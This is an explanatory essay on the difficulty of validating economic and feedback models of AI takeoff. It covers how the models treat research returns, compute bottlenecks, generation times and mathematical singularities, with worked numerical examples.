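# Validating simulations of AI trajectories that have no historical precedent

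## What these simulations compute and why they are hard to check

Simulations of AI trajectories are computer models that calculate how AI capabilities, spending on AI and the automation of AI research may grow over years or decades. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers have published several since 2023. Most concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating part of cognitive work to exceeding humans at nearly all of it, and especially whether takeoff lasts months, years or decades. The answer depends on a few quantities, above all how much progress a given amount of research effort yields once AI systems do the research. Nobody has observed those quantities under the conditions being simulated, so modellers infer them from other periods and fields, or guess. That leaves open whether to read the output as a forecast, a statement of what follows from certain assumptions, a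 ranking of the uncertainties or a scenario for planning.

### The two loops

In the research loop, researchers use an AI system to write code and run experiments, so they find improvements to training methods sooner. With these improvements, they can train a more capable system on the same chips, and that system takes over more of the research.

Algorithmic efficiency carries over from one round to the next. It is the inverse of the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple measure of it, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on GPT-2's own training objective. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Modellers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and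 call the product effective compute, so doubling either one doubles effective compute.

Capability has no natural unit. Two common measures are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Cunningham and his co-authors consider both measures flawed.

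The loop need not accelerate, because researchers make the easy improvements first and later ones take more effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 conclusion, that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, fails if ideas become harder to find fast enough. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs such as human labour and compute stay fixed. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. Much of the argument among modellers is about the return to research, or how many doublings of algorithmic efficiency come from each doubling of cumulative research input.

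In the economic loop, better AI earns revenue, which the developer spends on compute for larger training runs, experiments and more copies of its systems. All of these can raise capability again, so the loop can run without any new algorithm. It can operate across a whole economy, where the intermediate quantity is gross domestic product, or within a single company, where it is revenue. Cunningham and his co-authors regard the company-scale loop as plainly under way.

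In the economic loop, revenue is only loosely tied to compute spending. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors pay for most of their spending, so compute budgets depend more on what investors expect of future AI than on what present AI earns. The economic loop is probably also the slower of the two, since a new chip factory typically takes about two years from the start of construction to production.

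### Equations or actors

The models that have drawn the most attention are feedback models, in which a program updates a set of quantities, linked by equations, at each time step. One example is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions (formulas that turn inputs into output), which cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation. Their output determines how much capital, compute and automation are available at the next time step.

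Such a model has at most one decision-maker, so nobody in it has a rival. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by the research institute Epoch AI, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, capital, compute and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

An agent-based model simulates separate actors, such as companies and governments, and gives each its own rules, for example to match a competitor's training run or to halt after an accident. The trajectory results from how these actors interact. Such a model can represent a company that holds back a system because it has no close competitor, which *GATE* acknowledges it cannot do. However, each rule of behaviour is another assumption that needs evidence.

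### The main models

The recent line of work begins with *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. GATE followed in 2025. That year the research organisation Forethought also published models, by Davidson with Daniel Eth and with Tom Houlden, that focus on software and leave out the wider economy. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes in the most detail how AI takes over research work.

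Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that model too complex and too sensitive to one contested trend. He reduced it to eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The calibration by Cunningham and his co-authors is the newest entry. It produces a threshold and an estimate to compare with it, whereas the other models project events over time.

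| Model | Date | Size | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | June 2023 | Three linked production functions | How long from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them? |
| *GATE* | March 2025 | 37 parameters, plus 5 for optional extensions | How do AI investment, automation and economic growth drive one another? |
| Forethought models | 2025 | A few parameters, chiefly the return to research | Once AI does the research, does software progress accelerate without more hardware? |
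| AI Futures Model | December 2025, revised August 2026 | 33 parameters (December version) | When can AI do all the coding in an AI project, and how soon does superintelligence follow? |
| METR's model | February 2026 | 8 parameters | When does AI do 99% of AI research and development? |
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | A product of three elasticities | Are today's feedback loops strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration? |

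Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. In his model, crossing that gap took about twelve years if only human investment drove progress, and about five if AI also automated part of the research and of the wider economy. This feedback shortened the time by more than half, but it is the part of the model with the least historical evidence.

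He then did a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model many times with parameter values drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth, counting only runs that reached full automation by 2100.

The models differ in which loops they include and how they represent them. Kwa treats compute and human staff as fixed schedules, which leaves out the economic loop, and he points out that the AI Futures Model also omits effects on the broader economy. GATE measures research effort in dollars, so AI speeds up research in that model by enlarging the economy that pays for it. Two of these models can produce different dates from the same facts because they include different loops.

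Modelers also differ in what they claim for their results. Epoch AI calls GATE's outputs conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general dynamics. Davidson adjusted his model's output by eye to reach his own probabilities, moving the slow end of the range (the 90th percentile) from 12.5 years to 20. Kwa's title gives a date, but he writes in the text that he does not place much weight on it.

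### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that a program correctly computes what its equations specify. This can be difficult in GATE, where the planner typically chooses five numbers for each of 160 simulated years, 800 in all. The program looks for the best combination by gradient descent, a search in many small steps that can stop at a solution short of the best. To check for this, Epoch AI's modellers also have the program solve a cruder version of the problem. If the cruder plan leaves people better off, the main search has failed to find the best one.

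Clerical errors matter too. In the GATE paper, the table of inputs gives the default ceiling on software efficiency gains as 10,000, but the explanation below it gives 100,000. A reader would need the code to know which value a given run used. Careful work can solve these problems, though. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) judged that modellers of physical events can verify their models with a high degree of confidence, and that the major bottleneck is validation.

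Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model reproduces past data. GATE needs a constant that converts research spending into software progress. It assumes that software efficiency was growing by 70% a year on spending of $5 billion a year, takes the other parameters in the equation from earlier studies, and solves for the constant, which is about 0.03. Because the constant was chosen to produce 70% growth at the start, the model's match with that figure is not evidence that the model is right. The match also doesn't determine the equation's other parameters. Someone who assumes a different rate of diminishing returns can solve for a different constant, start from the same 70%, and get a very different projection for 2035.

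Validation means testing whether a model is good enough for a stated use, with evidence that was not used to build it. One common form is the backtest, in which modellers run a model from a past date and compare its output with what followed. The stated use matters because a model might be good enough to show that slower chip supply delays automation but far too crude to estimate the delay in years.

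Scientists in other fields have long disagreed about what validation can achieve. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, cited authors who considered it essential, others who considered it impossible, and others who held that tests can only show a model to be wrong. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that it is impossible in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. Natural systems are open, so modellers never know all the inputs and must fill the gaps with assumptions. As a result, different models can give the same output, and two errors can cancel each other out. Agreement with data therefore supports a model to some degree but cannot prove it true. Similarly, if a man has promised to stay at home when it rains, finding him there does not prove that it is raining.

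Five later checks of calibrated groundwater models found no accurate predictions. Such predictions usually failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed in ways they did not foresee.

The logical argument applies to every model of an open system, including weather models, which people rely on with good reason. By itself, then, it is not a special objection to simulations of AI. These simulations differ because their predictions are harder to check against outcomes. Weather forecasters learn each day how yesterday's forecast did, and the groundwater modellers could at least return to the site years later and take measurements.

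### No data from the period in question

Governments, companies and researchers want these models for a period in which AI does most AI research, but no data exist from that period. Kwa wrote in February 2026 that he would ideally backtest his model on earlier years, but that this is likely not feasible because automation, the main effect he was modelling, was minimal before 2025. If someone ran the model from 2020, it would have almost no automation to represent and would reduce to an extrapolation from growing compute and staff. A good match with events would support that extrapolation but would not test the research loop.

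METR's model starts by assuming that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. By Kwa's formula, this makes human researchers between 1.33 and 2 times as productive, while 99% automation would make them 100 times as productive. The model has to extrapolate to 99% automation from measurements made near the starting level, and Kwa calls the assumptions behind his parameter values "basically educated guesses".

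Most of the evidence so far about partial automation concerns uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work. Cunningham and his co-authors cite workers' own estimates of 1.4 to 2 in a METR survey of technical workers and roughly 4 in the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They find the size of these estimates hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. They found no published figures for another input, how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research. By their rough calculation, the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

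More data of this sort will help, up to a point. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This shortcut is valid while algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, but they do not expect it to hold if AI begins to improve itself in earnest, which is the event people want to know about.

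GATE's developers suggest a way to test such a model earlier. Interest rates and other market prices reflect what people expect, so a model that produced prices could be compared with the market years before takeoff. GATE cannot do this yet because it has a single planner, and so no trade to set prices. Even if the prices did agree, that would be evidence only about what investors believe, and investors have not seen the takeoff period either.

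## The research feedback equation and its threshold

Several of the models described above use the same equation for research progress. The economist Charles Jones devised it in the 1990s to explain the growth of national economies, and AI modellers have since given its symbols new meanings. In their version, two exponents determine whether the research loop speeds up or fades once AI does all the research.

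### Jones's equation

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, shows the same pattern in more recent data. US productivity growth has stayed level or fallen since the 1930s while the number of researchers has multiplied. Chip makers kept transistor density growing by about 35% a year from 1971, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

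Jones's answer was an equation in which ideas can become harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it like this:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast A is rising. Jones uses A for an economy's stock of ideas, while AI modellers usually use it for algorithmic efficiency. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

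The exponent λ determines how much parallel research effort adds to progress. Doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about half if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Ord caps λ at 1, while Jones allows any positive value.

The exponent β is how fast further improvements become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

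growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Each time A doubles, the growth rate that the same staff can achieve is multiplied by 2^(−β). Jones's data on chip density imply a β of about 0.2, so each doubling of density cut the growth rate from a given research effort to 87% of its previous level. For the US economy he finds a β of about 3, so each doubling of productivity cuts that growth rate to an eighth. Both estimates assume that λ is 1.

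With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows whenever β is above zero. Suppose β is 0.6 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. With a constant staff, efficiency reaches 2.3 times its starting level after one year and 6.2 times after three, whereas steady tripling would have reached 27 times. Steady growth requires a growing staff. In Jones's model, this ties long-run economic growth to population growth, since a larger population supplies more researchers.

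The same equation gives the return to research, r. When research effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, A becomes proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power λ/β, so r equals λ/β. For example, if r is 1.5 and research effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by about 15% a year.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then L = C · A, where C is the compute the developer has for running them and A is the amount of work they do per unit of compute. Doubling A lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

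Putting C · A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again gives

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Efficiency now has two opposing effects on its own growth. A higher A means more AI researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but also that the easy improvements have already been found, which lowers it through β. With compute fixed, everything except the last factor is constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so growth accelerates and sustains itself. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. Since r is λ/β, growth accelerates when r exceeds 1.

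The amount of compute affects how fast efficiency grows, but not which side of the threshold r is on. With λ at 0.6, doubling a developer's compute once makes the growth rate about 1.5 times as high at any given level of efficiency. If r is below 1, growth still fades from that higher rate.

The notation varies between papers. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which in this simple model equals what Cunningham and colleagues call the total elasticity. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 but Ord's r is 1.2. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to test whether the threshold has been passed, but values from different papers can't be compared without converting them.

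Whether C · A can replace L also depends on which kind of efficiency improves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, distinguish two kinds. If researchers find a way to run a system of given ability on half the compute, the developer can run twice as many copies, and L = C · A holds almost by definition. If they instead halve the compute needed to train such a system, the developer can train a better system on the same chips but does not get more copies. The equation then also requires the better system to be worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. This matters because the existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency.

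Kwa deals with the problem in METR's model by assuming that both kinds of efficiency improve at the same rate. Nobody has shown that this is true, or that the two kinds have the same return to research.

### Three paths from the same start

A numerical example, calculated from the equation and not taken from any published model, shows how much the threshold matters. A hypothetical developer has fully automated its research and has a fixed amount of compute. Its algorithmic efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, and λ is 0.6. Only β is uncertain, and it may be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

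If efficiency starts at 1 and t is the time in years, the solution is

A(t) = [1 − (λ − β) · g · t]^(−1/(λ − β))

where g is the starting growth rate, the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.099. With β at 0.4, the bracket after three years is 1 − 0.2 × 1.099 × 3, or about 0.341. Raising this to the power −5 gives 217. When β is 0.6 the formula does not apply, because it divides by zero, but the growth rate is then constant and efficiency simply triples each year.

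| β | r | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 times | 18 | 217 | 38,000 | Infinite at about 4.6 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3.0 times | 9 | 27 | 81 | Triples every year |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.7 times | 6.2 | 13 | 23 | Growth rate keeps falling |

All three values of β fall within the range of 0.3 to 1 that Kwa uses in METR's model, so a careful modeller considers them plausible. The value of λ is only illustrative. Kwa's exponent for labour comes to 0.1 to 0.35, because he attributes more of research output to compute than to labour. In his model, AI also never automates all of the research, so his projections do not follow these paths.

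Growth fades on the path with β at 0.8 because compute is fixed. If compute grew at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency would settle at three times that of compute. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. At that pace, efficiency growth would approach about 18-fold a year, even though r is only 0.75. The threshold therefore separates growth that sustains its own acceleration from growth that depends on outside inputs, and either kind can be fast. Growth is slower than exponential in Kwa's projections, but in most of them AI becomes at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035.

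### What the first year of data can show

After one year, the highest of the three figures in the example is only 28% above the lowest. Published figures for the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency differ far more. GATE starts at 70% a year, or 1.7-fold. The 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2 averages about 2.5-fold a year. Kwa assumes 5-fold, and Chan and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year.

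These figures differ partly because they cover different years and define capability differently, so measurement error doesn't explain the whole spread. An observer trying to identify the path would still have to choose among them. Kwa calls current estimates of algorithmic progress "still highly uncertain", and Cunningham and colleagues list its growth rate inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns.

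Uncertainty about the starting rate makes the problem worse. Suppose that β is 0.8 but efficiency initially grows at a rate of 4.1-fold a year instead of threefold. After one year it has risen 3.5 times, the same as on the accelerating path with β at 0.4, so the first year's total alone would not be enough to tell the two paths apart. After three years it has risen 21 times, compared with 217 times on the accelerating path.

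Within the year, the pace climbs from threefold to 4.1-fold a year on the accelerating path, but drops from 4.1-fold to threefold on the fading path. To tell the two paths apart, an observer would need several accurate measurements during the year and would have to know that nothing else had changed. In practice, the pace might rise because of new chips or because a larger share of the work is going to AI. Chan and his co-authors point out that compute and software progress have grown together in the past, so an estimate that credits software with the progress may include gains that depended on more compute.

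The paths become easier to tell apart over time. After two years the efficiency gains are 18-fold, 9-fold and about 6-fold, and even rough measurements might distinguish them if the starting rate were known. But by then the accelerating path has only about two and a half years left before the equation's solution becomes infinite, so decision-makers who want proof of acceleration before they act would get it late.

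Data from years of human research have a different weakness. During steady growth they determine only the ratio of λ to β, not the separate values. One modeller might set λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, and another might set them at 0.9 and 0.6. Both have an r of 1.5, so both can match the same steady history. Once AI takes over the research, the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.1 for the first modeller and 0.3 for the second. Starting from a threefold rate, the equation diverges after 9.1 years with the first pair and 3.0 years with the second. A backtest on the human period could support both models equally well, although their dates for the divergence are six years apart.

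All this assumes that the equation has the right form and that its exponents stay constant. Cunningham and his co-authors expect that the exponents may change, so acceleration at one time need not continue. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models mainly against growth of a few per cent a year. Even Jones's chip densities grew by 35% a year, far below a tripling. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell calls it implausible that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

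Ord's objection is more general. Whether growth runs to infinity depends on how returns behave at every later level of efficiency, including levels nobody has reached. Weak returns over one stretch can later become strong, and the reverse. He concludes that a measured exponent above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is limited evidence against it, unless there is a strong reason to trust a particular equation. He thinks it will be extremely hard to tell what comes next when the measured value is close to the threshold, because small differences there have large effects.

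### What a singularity in a model means

A curve has a mathematical singularity at a particular time if it rises without limit as it approaches that time. The equation above has one whenever r is greater than 1, and in the example it occurs at about 4.6 years. Some other equations produce growth that accelerates without ever reaching a singularity.

The word "singularity" also appears in results meant for a wider audience. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation that produces a singularity within six years, assuming that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Read literally, the result means that some quantity in the equations becomes infinite by then.

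Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen to the real quantity. Researchers expect the model to stop matching reality before then. Chan and colleagues argue that it must, because some problems have to be solved one after another and physical hardware can only run so fast. The return to research must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

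A model with a singularity can still be useful, just as an exponential curve can describe the early spread of bacteria that will later run out of food. According to Ord, proponents of such a model claim that its curve fits some substantial part of the trajectory better than equally simple alternatives. He also compares it with physics, where researchers often learn from a singularity where a theory must break down and a process it omits must take over.

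In the example, the point at which the equation stops working affects the size of the gain much more than its timing. The accelerating path reaches a 10,000-fold rise in efficiency after 3.8 years and a 100,000-fold rise after 4.1 years, so a tenfold error in the limit moves the date by about three months.

A projection can depend on the part of the curve close to a singularity even if it doesn't mention one. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Because the difference is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months, and they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared.

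Adding up all the later doublings in the same series puts the singularity at about 19 months. In this equation the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so it always reaches ten times its starting value when nine tenths of the time has passed. The tenfold figure therefore requires the equation to hold for most of the time leading up to a point where it cannot be true. It also requires a λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the staff more than doubles progress, the opposite of the duplication effect that Jones and Ord describe.

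Disputes about an "intelligence explosion" can depend on the same distinction. Cunningham and his co-authors define the term as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration driven by AI that compresses years of progress into months or less. A person could consistently expect the acceleration and reject the infinite growth. Ord adds that neither is necessary for danger, because if AI only made research ten times as fast and the progress curve kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress.

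### Efficiency and intelligence

In the example, a 217-fold gain in efficiency means that the same chips can do the work of 217 times as many AI researchers. It does not imply that any of them is more intelligent than at the start, so Ord says that a model of this kind describes an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He considers the lack of a model of a true intelligence explosion an important gap.

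He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more productive. Chan and his co-authors make the related point that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would add more to research than the equation accounts for.

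However, greater efficiency may not improve every ability. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suspects that performance may level off on tasks where it can't. If so, an AI system with unlimited compute might still be worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

Modellers who include intelligence itself in the equation must also choose a scale for it, and the shape of the curve depends on that choice. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Elo is logarithmic, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially over the same period. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no better reason to measure intelligence on one scale than on the other.

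Some scales can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a machine improves until it never fails, that time becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon works somewhat like this. An AI system with an infinite time horizon could complete the kinds of tasks in METR's test at any length without error, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which those tasks do not test.

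## Bottlenecks, ceilings and delays in the loop

The research feedback equation has labour as its only input, and every improvement feeds back immediately. Real developers also need compute for experiments and take months to train a new system. If a modeller adds either constraint, growth that was heading for a singularity may instead fade, or accelerate forever without reaching infinity, even with λ and β unchanged. The choice of equation can therefore determine the result before anyone estimates a parameter.

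### Researchers and experimental compute

To test an idea, AI researchers usually have to train a model with it, so research takes compute as well as labour. Suppose AI multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays fixed. How much research speeds up then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that keeps σ constant:

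F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how much F rises when γ is 0.5 and only labour increases.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 | 2.0 |
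| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on effort. That ceiling can still be high. Effort can at most double when σ is 0.5, but it can grow up to 512-fold when σ is 0.9.

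Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, substituted this formula for L in the feedback equation and held compute fixed. If σ is above 1, explosive growth still requires only λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, the requirement rises to (1−γ)λ > β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, since a constant staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

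With γ at 0.5, the accelerating example from the previous section (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4) keeps accelerating only if σ is above 1.

### Two answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case, when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the ratio of compute to staff rises by σ%. They estimated σ by regressing the log of the compute-to-staff ratio on the log of the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for lasting differences between companies.

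Some of the data are rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Wages come from company accounts where available, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The data on experimental compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, one to three, from a press report and applied it to every company in every year.

The regression gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, the same chips can run fewer such experiments. When they added training compute to the regression to account for this, σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically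 indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

Both results come from companies spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. A unit of compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so in the first version companies were shifting towards the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. But frontier models were growing so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the second version, companies were therefore spending a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, which implies that they could not replace it with labour.

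To choose between the versions, a researcher would need cases where compute became cheaper while frontier models stayed the same size, or the reverse. The decade had few such cases because companies scaled up training as chips improved. Experimental compute is also fixed at a third of training compute in the data, so every company has the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. The second regression therefore has training compute on both sides, which helps explain why it fits so closely. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio would not alter either value of σ if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

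The first version has better data, but its σ changed when training compute was added. If raw compute were the right input, σ should have stayed roughly the same. The estimate is also sensitive to how compute is priced. One alternative calculation gives 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu describe as qualitatively similar to their main result, although the two fall on opposite sides of 1, the value at which the condition for an explosion changes. In the second version, σ stays close to or below zero in all their checks.

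An experiment could provide better evidence. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. It would also help to know whether AI systems can learn to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. If they keep getting better at this, the same chips will yield more useful experiments, and compute will be less of a bottleneck even if σ is near zero.

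### Growth without a singularity

In the basic equation, progress depends on A raised to a power. Ord considers any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function of the current level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs if this integral is finite. It is finite when f(A) is A^1.2, as in the accelerating example, and infinite when f(A) is A, which gives exponential growth.

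Growth at a rate of A · log A lies between the two. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But A never reaches infinity in finite time, because the integral of 1/(A · log A) is log(log A), which also has no limit. If A starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three.

This equation could describe a population of A AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A. Ord does not think this case is likely on its own, because duplicated work or diminishing returns could easily push growth outside this narrow range. But a modeller who models growth as a power of A rules the case out from the start.

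### The time one trip round the loop takes

Ord's stronger argument concerns delay. AI researchers have to devise a better training method, train a system with it and put that system to work before it can help to build its successor. He calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time, and replaces the continuous equation with steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If generation time is constant, or shrinks but never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of trips around the loop fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on every date, however steep f is. For a singularity, A must grow without limit from trip to trip, and generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period.

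Ord illustrates this with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AIs do the research that keeps doubling chip speeds, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If the times shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and there is no singularity, even if each trip around the loop multiplies A enormously.

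A fixed delay prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be fast. Suppose the developer in the accelerating example puts its improved AI researchers to work only every six months. By direct calculation, the singularity at 4.6 years disappears, but efficiency still rises 10,000-fold in just over five years, compared with 3.8 years when feedback is instant.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. It can take decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months to improve the main training stage, and only seconds to redesign the software around a model. The fastest loops affect a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly.

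Ord thinks it plausible that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the generation time, settle into a faster exponential once that time can't fall any further, and finally level off at a ceiling. The limits of neural networks, silicon chips or training data might set that ceiling far below any limit on intelligence itself. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Reporting doubling times would not be enough, because they can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays constant.

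### Algorithms that need more compute

Some algorithmic improvements are worth little until a developer has the compute to use them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold rise in training efficiency that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the innovations together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

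They then trained LSTMs, an older type of network, and transformers, which replaced LSTMs in language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to early transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data reduced it another 3.7-fold. In all, they account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

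Most of that gain is an extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. They also warn that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. This weakness matters less for their point that the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. They consider a series of transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. These have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each input. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because their advantage over those stays at twofold. A modeller who took the 63% figure as the speed of research would be counting growth in compute as new ideas.

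Modellers usually assume that capability is C = A · T, where T is training compute, and infer A from whatever progress T cannot explain. Cunningham and his co-authors contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 under both formulas. If A rises again to 1,000, the first formula gives 100,000, but the second still gives 10,000 until the developer obtains more compute. Under the second formula, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep inventing better algorithms without building a more capable system.

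The two formulas give identical results while A is below T, so a record of frontier models from a period of rapidly growing compute may fit both perfectly. Their results differ only when algorithms overtake compute, as they might once AI does the research. Experiments that run new algorithms on small budgets can provide evidence earlier, which is why the work of Gundlach and colleagues is useful. Cunningham and his co-authors treat it as conclusive evidence against C = A · T, but the extrapolations don't support so strong a claim.

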